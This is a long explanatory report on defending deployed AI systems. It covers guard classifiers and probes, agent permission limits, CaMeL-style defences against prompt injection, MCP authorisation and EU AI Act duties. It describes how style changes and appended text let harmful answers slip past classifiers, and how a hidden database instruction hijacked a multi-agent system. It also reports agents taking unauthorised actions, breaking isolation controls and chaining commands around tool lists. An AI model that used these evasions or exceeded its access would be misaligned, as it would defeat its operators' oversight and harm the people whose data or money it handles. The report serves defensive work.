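Guard models' performance varies with the chat model they check. Liu and colleagues ran guard models on answers from ten chat models, and Llama Guard 3's F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 60.0 for Llama 2's answers to 91.2 for Starling's. Some of this gap may come from differences in how often the chat models gave harmful answers, rather than from their style, because F1 tends to fall when harmful answers are rare and a larger share of alerts are false. The chat models are also several years old.

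To isolate the effect of style, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, rewrote 100 answers as bullet points, news reports or stories, and had people confirm that the harmful ones were still harmful. When the answers read like stories, one classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. Llama Guard 3's false alarms rose from 12% to 18%, only three more mistakes among 50 harmless answers. The sample is too small to predict the pharmacy's error rates, but it shows that style alone can change them.

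Classifiers do much worse on answers that models give under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety classifiers' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 answers from four models. On average, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. For plain harmful requests, one classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the classification threshold did not solve the problem, because the scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones. The sample included only answers that another classifier had already flagged, so it contains many difficult cases, and the four classifiers would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

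Language can affect a guard's accuracy as much as style does. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports a multilingual test in which Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 66.4 on English answers and 46.8 on Arabic ones, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 78.4 and 77.2. Llama Guard 4 also scored lower than Llama Guard 3 in all nine languages listed, so installing the newest version of a guard can make a company's protection worse.

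Agents are harder to check because each step may look harmless on its own. The pharmacy's agent normally opens patients' records and sends emails, but emailing a patient's record to a stranger is a serious breach. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that general-purpose models judged logs of agents' work much better than existing guard models did, probably because developers had trained the guards mainly on short chats. AgentDoG itself is a small guard model trained on agents' logs. On one test it reached an F1 of 92.7%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5.2 and 95.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

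There is less evidence on how well such guards work when the agent's model changes. *StepGuard* (2026) compares several guards in working agents, but the agent runs on the same Qwen model in all its main experiments. Another model might call tools in a different order or explain its actions less, which might make the guards less effective.

The main model's reasoning needs checking too if anyone can read it. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a model that refused to explain how to get a banned spray past airport security but, in its reasoning, described ways to hide it. Most tests of guards cover only prompts and final answers, so a good score doesn't show that a guard can judge gpt-oss's visible reasoning.

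### Attackers and shared blind spots

Guards are weaker against people who set out to fool them. Eiras and colleagues found that adding text to harmful answers could make some classifiers let all of them through. Kramár and colleagues write that their improvements did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The pharmacy therefore shouldn't give its agent dangerous permissions on the assumption that the guard will catch every attack.

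Some critics argue that a guard will fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. Most guards are also language models trained on similar text. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard is a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. A disguised request that gets past the model may therefore get past the guard too.

The evidence that classifiers share weaknesses with the models they watch is indirect. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the classifiers often made the same mistakes. For example, one classifier's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% on answers that every other classifier had misjudged. Averaging their scores did not help much. These shared weaknesses are a good reason not to rely on a vote among several classifiers, but the results don't show that the models being watched have the same weaknesses.

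There is some direct evidence that a classifier doesn't share all the blind spots of the model it monitors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built on the internal calculations of Reflection AI's model Beam, which should make it more likely than other classifiers to share Beam's blind spots. The researchers replayed attacks that had already beaten Beam, and the classifier caught about 93%. The share of all attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had never faced the classifier and could not adapt to it, and 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested still had at least one successful attack that raised no alert.

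A company can measure the overlap itself by running its guard on the test cases its model failed. Suppose the pharmacy's model refuses 95% of harmful requests and its guard catches 95%. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.25% of harmful requests get past both. But if the guard catches 70% of the requests that fool the model, 1.5% get through, six times as many. The pharmacy should repeat the test after every model change, because the new model will fail on different cases.

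### When the vendor has a classifier too

A closed vendor writes one policy for the classifiers it runs on all its customers' traffic, and the pharmacy may not be able to read the full rules. Some arrangements fall in between, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which *AgentGuardian* (2026) compares with similar tools. It runs on the host's service but enforces filters that the customer defines.

Alerts go to whoever runs the classifier. The pharmacy's staff see alerts from their own classifier and can look up the customer's earlier messages. When the vendor's classifier acts, the pharmacy may see only a refusal or an error, while the vendor's staff see a pattern across many companies. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are designed to give companies some of this missing information by sending warnings to their own staff.

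When both classifiers check a request, either company can block it, and the other can't overrule the block. If the pharmacy's classifier blocks the request first, the vendor never sees it and can't connect it with similar attempts elsewhere. If only the vendor's classifier blocks it, the customer gets no answer, and the vendor may count the request against the pharmacy's account.

Two classifiers also produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they block between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they block the same ones. The pharmacy's logs should record which classifier blocked each request. Otherwise its engineers might loosen their own threshold to fix refusals that come from the vendor's classifier.

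Using a closed general-purpose model as the guard can cause a different conflict, because a guard must read harmful text and the model's vendor may object to receiving it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of the cases, compared with 0.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because sending them harmful text often led to account suspensions. A company that hosts an open-weight guard avoids this problem and can keep the same guard when it changes its main model.

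### Reading the model's internal activations

Beam's classifier is a probe, a small classifier that checks a language model's activations for signs of harm rather than reading the text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model produces as it processes each word. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the system raises an alert.

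Probes need little extra computation because the main model has already done most of it. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes were about as accurate as a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Alfano and colleagues' probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in records of agents' work, while Kimi K3, reading the text, detected 72.7%. The researchers had trained the probe on about a million passages labelled under their policy, whereas Kimi was given only written instructions. Kimi did, however, raise fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary programming sessions.

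A probe needs access to the model's activations, which closed services don't normally give their customers. Google can run probes on Gemini, and its customers benefit but can't inspect or adjust them. A company that hosts its own model can run probes itself. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a tool that runs them while the model writes and can stop an answer before the next word.

A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on. At each layer, Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per word or part of a word, and Qwen2.5-14B produces 5,120, so a probe for one does not fit the other. Even when two models produce lists of the same length, the 17th number in one has no particular connection with the 17th in the other.

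Probes don't always have to be retrained for each new model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and used them unchanged on models fine-tuned from those bases, some by the same developers and some by others. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but they flagged 29–42% of prompts that only sounded harmful. A pharmacy gets many prompts of this kind, such as a parent asking how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler.

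In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes from one model to an unrelated one. They ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models, calculated the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. Across 30 pairings of six models, probes for tasks such as spotting unsafe prompts kept at least 94% of their advantage over guessing. The method worked less well on long documents and on predicting how a model would behave. It also needs the activations of both models, so it can't move a probe to a closed service.

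When Alpman and Altun moved a probe to a new model and set its threshold to give 5% false alarms on one kind of harmless prompt, it gave 31% on another kind. A probe trained directly on the new model gave 27%, so most of the error came from setting the threshold on the wrong kind of prompt rather than from moving the probe.

### Resetting the threshold

The same threshold can flag more of one kind of harmless traffic than another, even when the model stays the same. Alfano and colleagues chose a threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions. It then flagged 0.56% of ordinary programming sessions and 5.73% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. The pharmacy should therefore set separate thresholds for its customer assistant and for the tool its programmers use.

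Before an organization switches models, it can collect 5,000 harmless exchanges with the new one, perhaps from the small share of work it already sends to its fallback model, and have the guard classifier score the answers. If it wants a 1% false alarm rate, it sets the threshold at the score that 50 of the 5,000 answers exceed. The true rate is then probably between 0.7% and 1.3%.

Next, the pharmacy needs harmful examples to measure how often the guard detects harm. Finding 200 in real traffic would mean reading about 200,000 requests, so it makes more sense to run the new model on harmful cases from the test suite and record its answers. With 200 examples, a measured detection rate of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If no threshold gives acceptable rates of both false alarms and missed harm, as happened in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the pharmacy needs a different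 guard.

The policy carries over to the new model, but the threshold does not:

| Part of the control | When the main model changes |
|---|---|
| Written policy | Carries over unchanged |
| Deployer's guard model and its threshold | Carries over after recalibration |
| Closed vendor's own classifier | Does not carry over to another vendor |
| Probe, if the new model is open-weight | Must be rebuilt or mapped to the new model, then recalibrated |
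| Probe, if the new model is closed | Does not carry over |

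## Limits on what an agent can do

If a hostile email gets past both a model's training and a guard model, the harm depends on what the agent can do. Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. If the wholesaler's bank accepts payments only to 60 listed suppliers, it will reject a transfer to a thief's account whether the request came from Claude, Qwen or a clerk. The bank only has to compare an account number with a list, not judge text, so its error rate doesn't depend on a new model's writing style.

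A limit on an agent holds regardless of the model's behavior only if it is enforced outside the model. If the agent's instructions tell it never to pay more than £5,000, the model may fail to follow that instruction, or an attacker may prompt it to break the rule. A payment system that enforces the same limit will block larger payments whatever the model writes.

Limits also have to match the agent's job. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs. One was an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The agents didn't need to break out of their test environment because it already gave them more access than the testers meant them to use.

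### From identity to undo

The wholesaler can start by giving the agent its own account instead of a clerk's. Payment records then show which payments the agent made, and staff can shut the agent off without locking out the clerk. If the agent works for several people, its requests should also identify the person who asked, as they do at the hospital's gateway. Standards for this are still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher, et al.). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the draft.

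The agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a key or token. A thief who copies a permanent key can use it until the company notices, which might take 30 days. A token that expires after 15 minutes limits the thief to 15 minutes, unless the thief can request new ones. Credentials are safer still if the model never sees them and the surrounding software adds them to each request. The agent product Kody works this way, and *Least privilege for AI agents, a practical setup* (Dodds, 2026) combines this approach with expiry dates and lists of approved hosts. Short-lived credentials do little against hijacking, though, because a hijacked agent has a valid token.

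Setting permissions for each tool can limit what a hijacked agent can do. Microsoft advises giving an agent "the smallest permission set required for the current task". The invoice agent has to read invoices, look up orders and request payments, but it doesn't need to add suppliers or change their bank details. Narrow tools also help, because looking up orders by number reveals them one at a time instead of all at once, as a tool that runs any database query could.

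If the agent runs code, perhaps to read an unusual spreadsheet, it should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds only the files for that job. Microsoft took a similar approach with its Azure SRE Agent, which helps keep cloud services running. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials made it more autonomous but less safe. As a compromise, Microsoft moved control from the model to the software that runs it.

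A network allow-list lets the sandbox connect only to named addresses, such as the bank and the order system. Such a list could have kept the Institute's agents away from public software projects. But data can still leak through an approved address if outsiders can read what the agent posts there, as they can on a public code-sharing site.

A spending cap needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. With only a £5,000 limit per payment, an agent could make 80 payments and spend £400,000. The wholesaler therefore also limits the combined spending of all its agents to £20,000 a day.

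Larger payments wait for a person's approval. The approval screen should take the recipient, amount and invoice number directly from the payment request, because a hijacked agent could describe a fraudulent payment as a routine bill. If the agent then changes any of these details, it should have to ask again. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and that only 49% can audit every action their agents take.

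An agent needs approval for fewer actions if staff can undo what it does. Deleted files can stay in a recycling bin for 30 days, a payment can wait overnight before it leaves the bank, and an email can wait ten minutes before it goes out. The agent must not have permission to empty the bin or shorten either wait.

All eight limits carry over unchanged when the model changes, and none of them requires access to the weights.

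### Two models, one invoice agent

Suppose the wholesaler has £400,000 in its bank account, receives 200 hostile emails a year and is choosing between two models. A hostile email hijacks one model 0.5% of the time and the other 8.5% of the time, the lowest and highest rates in the Gray Swan competition.

| | Model hijacked 0.5% of the time | Model hijacked 8.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hijacks a year | 1 | 17 |
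| Most that one hijack can send to a stranger, with no limits | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Most that one hijack can send to a stranger, with the payee list | £0 | £0 |
| Most that one hijack can wrongly pay listed suppliers, with the list and daily cap | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Expected wrong payments a year, if every hijack reaches the cap | £20,000 | £340,000 |

The figures with the cap assume that staff check payments every evening and catch each hijack the same day. The payee list and cap limit the damage from one hijack equally for both models, but they don't change how often hijacks happen. With the less resistant model, the wholesaler would still have 17 incidents a year to deal with instead of one, so it has a good reason to prefer the more resistant model.

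The payee list works only if the agent can't change it. Fraudsters often pose as suppliers and email companies new bank details. An employee should confirm any such change by calling a number the company already has, not the one in the email.

A hijacked agent can still pay a listed supplier twice. The wholesaler can usually get this money back, unless the supplier sent the hostile email or has since gone bankrupt. The payment system can prevent most double payments, whichever model the agent uses, by accepting each purchase order only once and never for more than the amount ordered. An attacker could still use up the daily cap by having the agent pay bills early, leaving other suppliers unpaid until the next day.

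Leaks are harder to limit. The agent is allowed to answer suppliers' emails, so a dishonest supplier could trick it into including a competitor's prices in a reply. The payee list and the cap wouldn't stop this, because the recipient is on the approved list and no money moves. The wholesaler could restrict replies to a template that contains only the invoice number and payment date. If the agent has to write freely, the wholesaler needs to track where the information in each message came from.

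### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposed such a system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They called it CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides the work between two models. The model that can use tools never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads it instead.

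This division alone leaves a gap. A hostile email can't give orders to the model that has the tools, but it can make the reading model return a false detail, such as the thief's account number. CaMeL closes this gap by tracking every piece of data. If a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay the bill in today's email from a paper supplier, CaMeL works as follows:

1. A planning model sees the clerk's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
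2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it needs a detail from the email, it asks the reading model, which has to answer in a fixed format such as a number.
3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from the email keeps the email's label.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a piece of code that the company has written. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the policy receives the requested action, its details and their labels, and then allows or denies the action.

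A hidden instruction in the email to send the customer list to a stranger has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and its program has no step that sends the list. If the email causes the reading model to return a thief's account number, the policy check shows that the number isn't a known supplier's. In the version that Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the system can then ask the user to approve the action.

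The labels can also stop the leak described above. The competitor's prices carry a label that allows only the wholesaler's staff and that competitor to read them. Any reply the reading model writes using those prices inherits the label, so the policy blocks the agent from sending it to another supplier.

CaMeL needs only the models' text, so it works with both closed and open-weight models and can combine the two. Willison notes that reading is easier than planning, so a small model on the company's own machines can read the emails. A closed vendor's larger model can write the plan without seeing them.

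### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the free testing framework. CaMeL completed 77% of the ordinary tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It stopped nearly all the attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

The loss in completed tasks was much larger in a later test on newer models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer system called ELBA on 21 AgentDojo tasks set in a workplace chat service. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when not under attack.

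| System | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 15 | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| CaMeL with policies | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| ELBA without policies | 18 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| ELBA with policies | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Most of the loss came from the policies, which can block useful work along with attacks, because a user may want the agent to post something it found on a website. In a separate, more adversarial test, agents with policies resisted every attack, while agents without them resisted only 58–85%, depending on the model. The main experiments didn't show this benefit because both systems resisted every attack even without policies.

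ELBA does better than CaMeL because it can write new programs as information arrives, whereas CaMeL commits to one plan at the start. This made ELBA about three times slower. ELBA's own developers ran the comparison, and 21 tasks is a small sample, but ELBA also did better in the larger set of runs under attack. FIDES, an earlier system from Microsoft, also plans one step at a time while hiding untrusted text from the planning model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that FIDES caused only a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo.

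A company can also avoid some of the drawbacks by building narrower agents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction is a serious loss for a general assistant, but it matters less for the invoice agent, which does much the same thing every day. The wholesaler can write one plan for paying an invoice, have an engineer check it, and reuse it.

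### Where tracking fails

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and the third sent messages. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

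The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. Without CaMeL, attacks hijacked GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24.6% and GPT-5.5 in none. When each agent used CaMeL, the highest rate was 0.5%, and with the separate channels no attack succeeded on any model. CaMeL therefore reduced the gap between the most and least vulnerable models from 36 percentage points to half a point.

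Models differed more in how much useful work their agents could still do. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Many tasks failed because they turned out partway through to need a step missing from the agent's plan. A company that uses CaMeL can keep its policies when it changes models, but it has to retest how much work the agent can finish.

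Plans are especially hard to write in advance for agents that operate a computer screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planning model wrote out alternative branches for everything it expected to find on the screen. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could influence which branch the agent took. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click through to the attacker's website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also finds that a trusted plan alone doesn't prevent this.

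The labels can also miss ways that untrusted data influences a value. Suppose a program sets a payment's priority to "normal" and changes it to "high" only if an email says the bill is urgent. An attacker could keep the priority at "normal" by leaving the word "urgent" out of the email, but CaMeL may still label the value as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies gaps of this kind in CaMeL and concludes that such a guarantee "holds only where the tracking reaches".

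Systems like CaMeL also assume that the planning model is trustworthy, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states. If a company uses a downloaded model with a backdoor as the planner, the clerk's own request could trigger the backdoor, and the model could write a harmful plan without reading any hostile text. A policy might still block the harmful action, and the bank's payee list would still apply.

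### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A company can put its order system behind an MCP server, a program that offers the system's functions as tools to any compatible agent. The company can then keep the same server and permissions when it changes models. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

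The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Its permission rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), are optional and cover servers that agents reach over the web. When the invoice agent first contacts such a server, the server refuses access and names the permission required, such as reading files. The user logs in to an authorisation server, a separate service that issues tokens, and approves the request. The agent receives a token for that one MCP server and must include it with every request. The MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other server, so a dishonest server can't reuse the agent's token elsewhere. But this protection works only if the authorisation server supports it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

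The July version also requires an agent's software to check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply names one, and forbids it from using one server's credentials with another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that both practices are already established in ordinary web logins. Companies can also use an extension to manage access centrally through their employee login system.

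Many servers fall well short of these rules. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and addresses.

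The team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the login standard that MCP's rules rely on, and found at least one flaw in each. This sample probably makes corporate servers look worse than they are, because the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes another survey, which found 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run commands on the server without logging in.

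Even a server that follows the rules has weaknesses. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns about the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate access that an attacker tricks into misusing it. It also warns that MCP servers installed on an employee's computer run with the same privileges as the program that starts them, so a malicious one could read or delete the employee's files. *Why MCP security is different* says that a server's operator can change a tool's description after a company has approved it. Agents read these descriptions to decide how to use a tool, so the new text could contain a hostile instruction. The company can save the approved description and block the tool if the description changes.

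MCP's rules also can't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its access. When the invoice agent requests a fraudulent payment, its token is genuine, so the company still needs the payee list and the cap.

### Permissions that grow over time

An agent tends to collect permissions. Under MCP's rules, when an agent needs a new permission, its software should request a token that covers the new permission and all the earlier ones. This prevents a long task from failing halfway, but an agent that reads invoices on Monday, makes payments on Tuesday and corrects a supplier's address on Friday may be able to do all three from then on. If a server doesn't specify which permission it requires, the agent's software asks for every permission the server lists.

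The company can counter this by starting each job with only the basic permissions and letting the extra ones expire when the job ends. It can also compare the permissions each agent has with the ones it uses. If the invoice agent has 12 permissions but used only five of them in the past 90 days, its owner can remove the other seven. This may occasionally break a task that runs once a year, but the agent can request the permission again.

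### Approval fatigue

People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Suppose the invoice agent makes 100 payments a day and a clerk spends two minutes checking each one. The clerk would spend three hours and 20 minutes a day on checks, and would check 25,000 payments over 250 working days. If each hijack leads to one fraudulent payment, the clerk would see one fraud in about 1,500 requests with the easily hijacked model, and one in 25,000 with the more resistant one. A safer model therefore makes the clerk's job more monotonous and the rare fraud easier to miss.

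Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue as a limitation of CaMeL, because its policies may often have to ask the user for approval. The wholesaler can reduce these requests by requiring approval only for new payees, changed bank details and payments above £5,000. If that leaves five requests a day, the clerk has time to phone the supplier about any request that looks strange. The wholesaler can also add a few simulated fraudulent requests each month to measure how many the clerk catches.

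### Gaps that a more capable model may find

The software that enforces an agent's limits can have flaws. *Language-Based Agent Control* cites a March 2026 bug report saying that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could get around its list of permitted tools by chaining commands together. A weaker model might never try this, but a stronger one might do it because it is the quickest way to finish a task.

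Stronger models have already got past more serious barriers. When OpenAI's models broke out of the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, they circumvented the controls meant to isolate them, according to Bhushan. A limit that held for one model might therefore fail for its successor. Before giving a new model real access, a company can put it in a copy of the agent's environment, with fake data and no route to real systems, and instruct it to try to get out.

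A sandbox that contains no bank password is safer than one that contains the password and a rule against using it, because it leaves the agent less to exploit. Limits are also safer when another organisation enforces them. An agent that takes over the wholesaler's server might rewrite the wholesaler's spending rules, but it would also have to break into the bank to change a payee list held there.

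## Legal duties and contracts across vendors

Some of a company's legal duties stay the same whichever model it uses. Suppose a hotel group uses AI to rank job applicants in Dublin, Chicago and San Francisco. If the ranking unlawfully favours younger people, the group can be liable as the employer, whether it used Claude or ran gpt-oss on its own servers. Either way, it also has to protect the applicants' personal data. But the choice of model can change who has to document the system, who pays to defend a copyright claim and who notices a security breach first.

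### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most duties on providers and fewer on deployers. It uses "provider" for both a developer that puts a model on the market and a company that builds a system around one, such as a tool for ranking applicants. If the hotel group buys a finished ranking tool, the tool's vendor is the system's provider and the group is its deployer. If the group builds the tool for its own use, it is both provider and deployer.

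The extra duties come from building the system, so the group would also have them if it built the tool on Claude. But a company that replaces a purchased tool with downloaded weights usually has to build the rest of the system itself.

| Duty | Purchased tool with a closed model | Group's own tool on self-hosted gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Inform applicants, supervise the tool, keep its logs | Hotel group | Hotel group |
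| Manage the tool's risks, document it, assess whether it meets the Act | Tool's vendor | Hotel group |
| Summarise the model's training data for the public | Model's developer | OpenAI |
| Explain the model's limits to companies that build on it | Model's developer | Possibly nobody, because of the open-source exemption |

A company can also become a provider without building anything. Under Article 25, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this happens when the company changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The group could do this by having staff use a general AI office assistant to rank applicants.

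### What model developers have to do

Since 2 August 2025, the Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Its developer must document the model for regulators, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU also needs a representative there.

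The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk". Their developers also have to evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can add smaller models to this group, and it has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension doesn't cover gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025.

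Developers of open-source models don't have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and it requires public weights and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model without paying. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out licences that allow only research or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have required such permission above 700 million monthly users.

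The larger gpt-oss model probably qualifies. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours. If the chips averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold. A deployer may therefore be entitled to less documentation for gpt-oss than for a closed model.

Open-source systems have a separate exemption, but it would not help the hotel group. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exemption does not apply to systems that are high-risk or that fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

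### When fine-tuning creates a new model

A company that fine-tunes a model can become the provider of a new general-purpose model, but this is rare. The Commission's usual threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that is 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's researchers used 2,200 chip-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, equal to about 0.1% of gpt-oss-120b's training compute.

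The threshold is much lower if the company can't find out or estimate the original compute. For an ordinary model, it is then a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 23,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed above, which would cost around $46,000.

Cursor said that Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2, accounted for only a quarter of the compute behind the product. If so, the modification took three times as much compute as the base model. That is probably enough to make Cursor's maker the provider of a new model in the EU, as long as a coding model counts as general-purpose. The company's duties would cover only the changes, including the new training data.

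A company can also take on the developer's duties without changing the model. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the European Commission's guidelines treat whoever builds the model into a system for that market as the model's provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

### High-risk uses and the new dates

Ranking job applicants is one of the Act's high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also report risks and incidents, and tell workers and the people affected by the system's decisions that it is being used.

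These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the transparency duties in Article 50, as the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI (softened in July 2026) |
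| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those developers; transparency duties, such as disclosing deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent and on child abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
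| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The newest bans affect companies that replace a closed image service with an open-weight model. A company may not sell a system that foreseeably produces prohibited images unless the system has reasonable safeguards against them. Someone selling a photo editor built on a downloaded model may therefore have to add filters that a closed service used to supply. A business that only uses the editor breaks the ban if it makes prohibited images with it.

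High-risk systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2030 anyway.) The regulation does not specify whether a new model counts as such a change. If the hotel group launches its tool in June 2027 and has to replace the model a year later, it may have to meet all the high-risk rules. It would have a better argument that the replacement is not a significant change if its original design already included the fallback model.

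The Act also requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The July regulation added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking this rule. It is unclear how OpenAI could make such an agreement with everyone who downloads gpt-oss, or whether its licence and model card would be enough.

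### Federal procurement in the United States

The US government can exclude a supplier under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A council reviews the supplier and recommends an order. The Department of Homeland Security can then issue one for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The first order excluded Acronis, a Swiss-based cybersecurity company, from intelligence work.

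In an order dated 24 July 2026, DHS told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. It published the order almost three months later. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That wording could include a product built on a renamed, fine-tuned DeepSeek model, and a buyer might discover the model's origin only from a bill of materials. The order excludes national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. It does not stop private businesses from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

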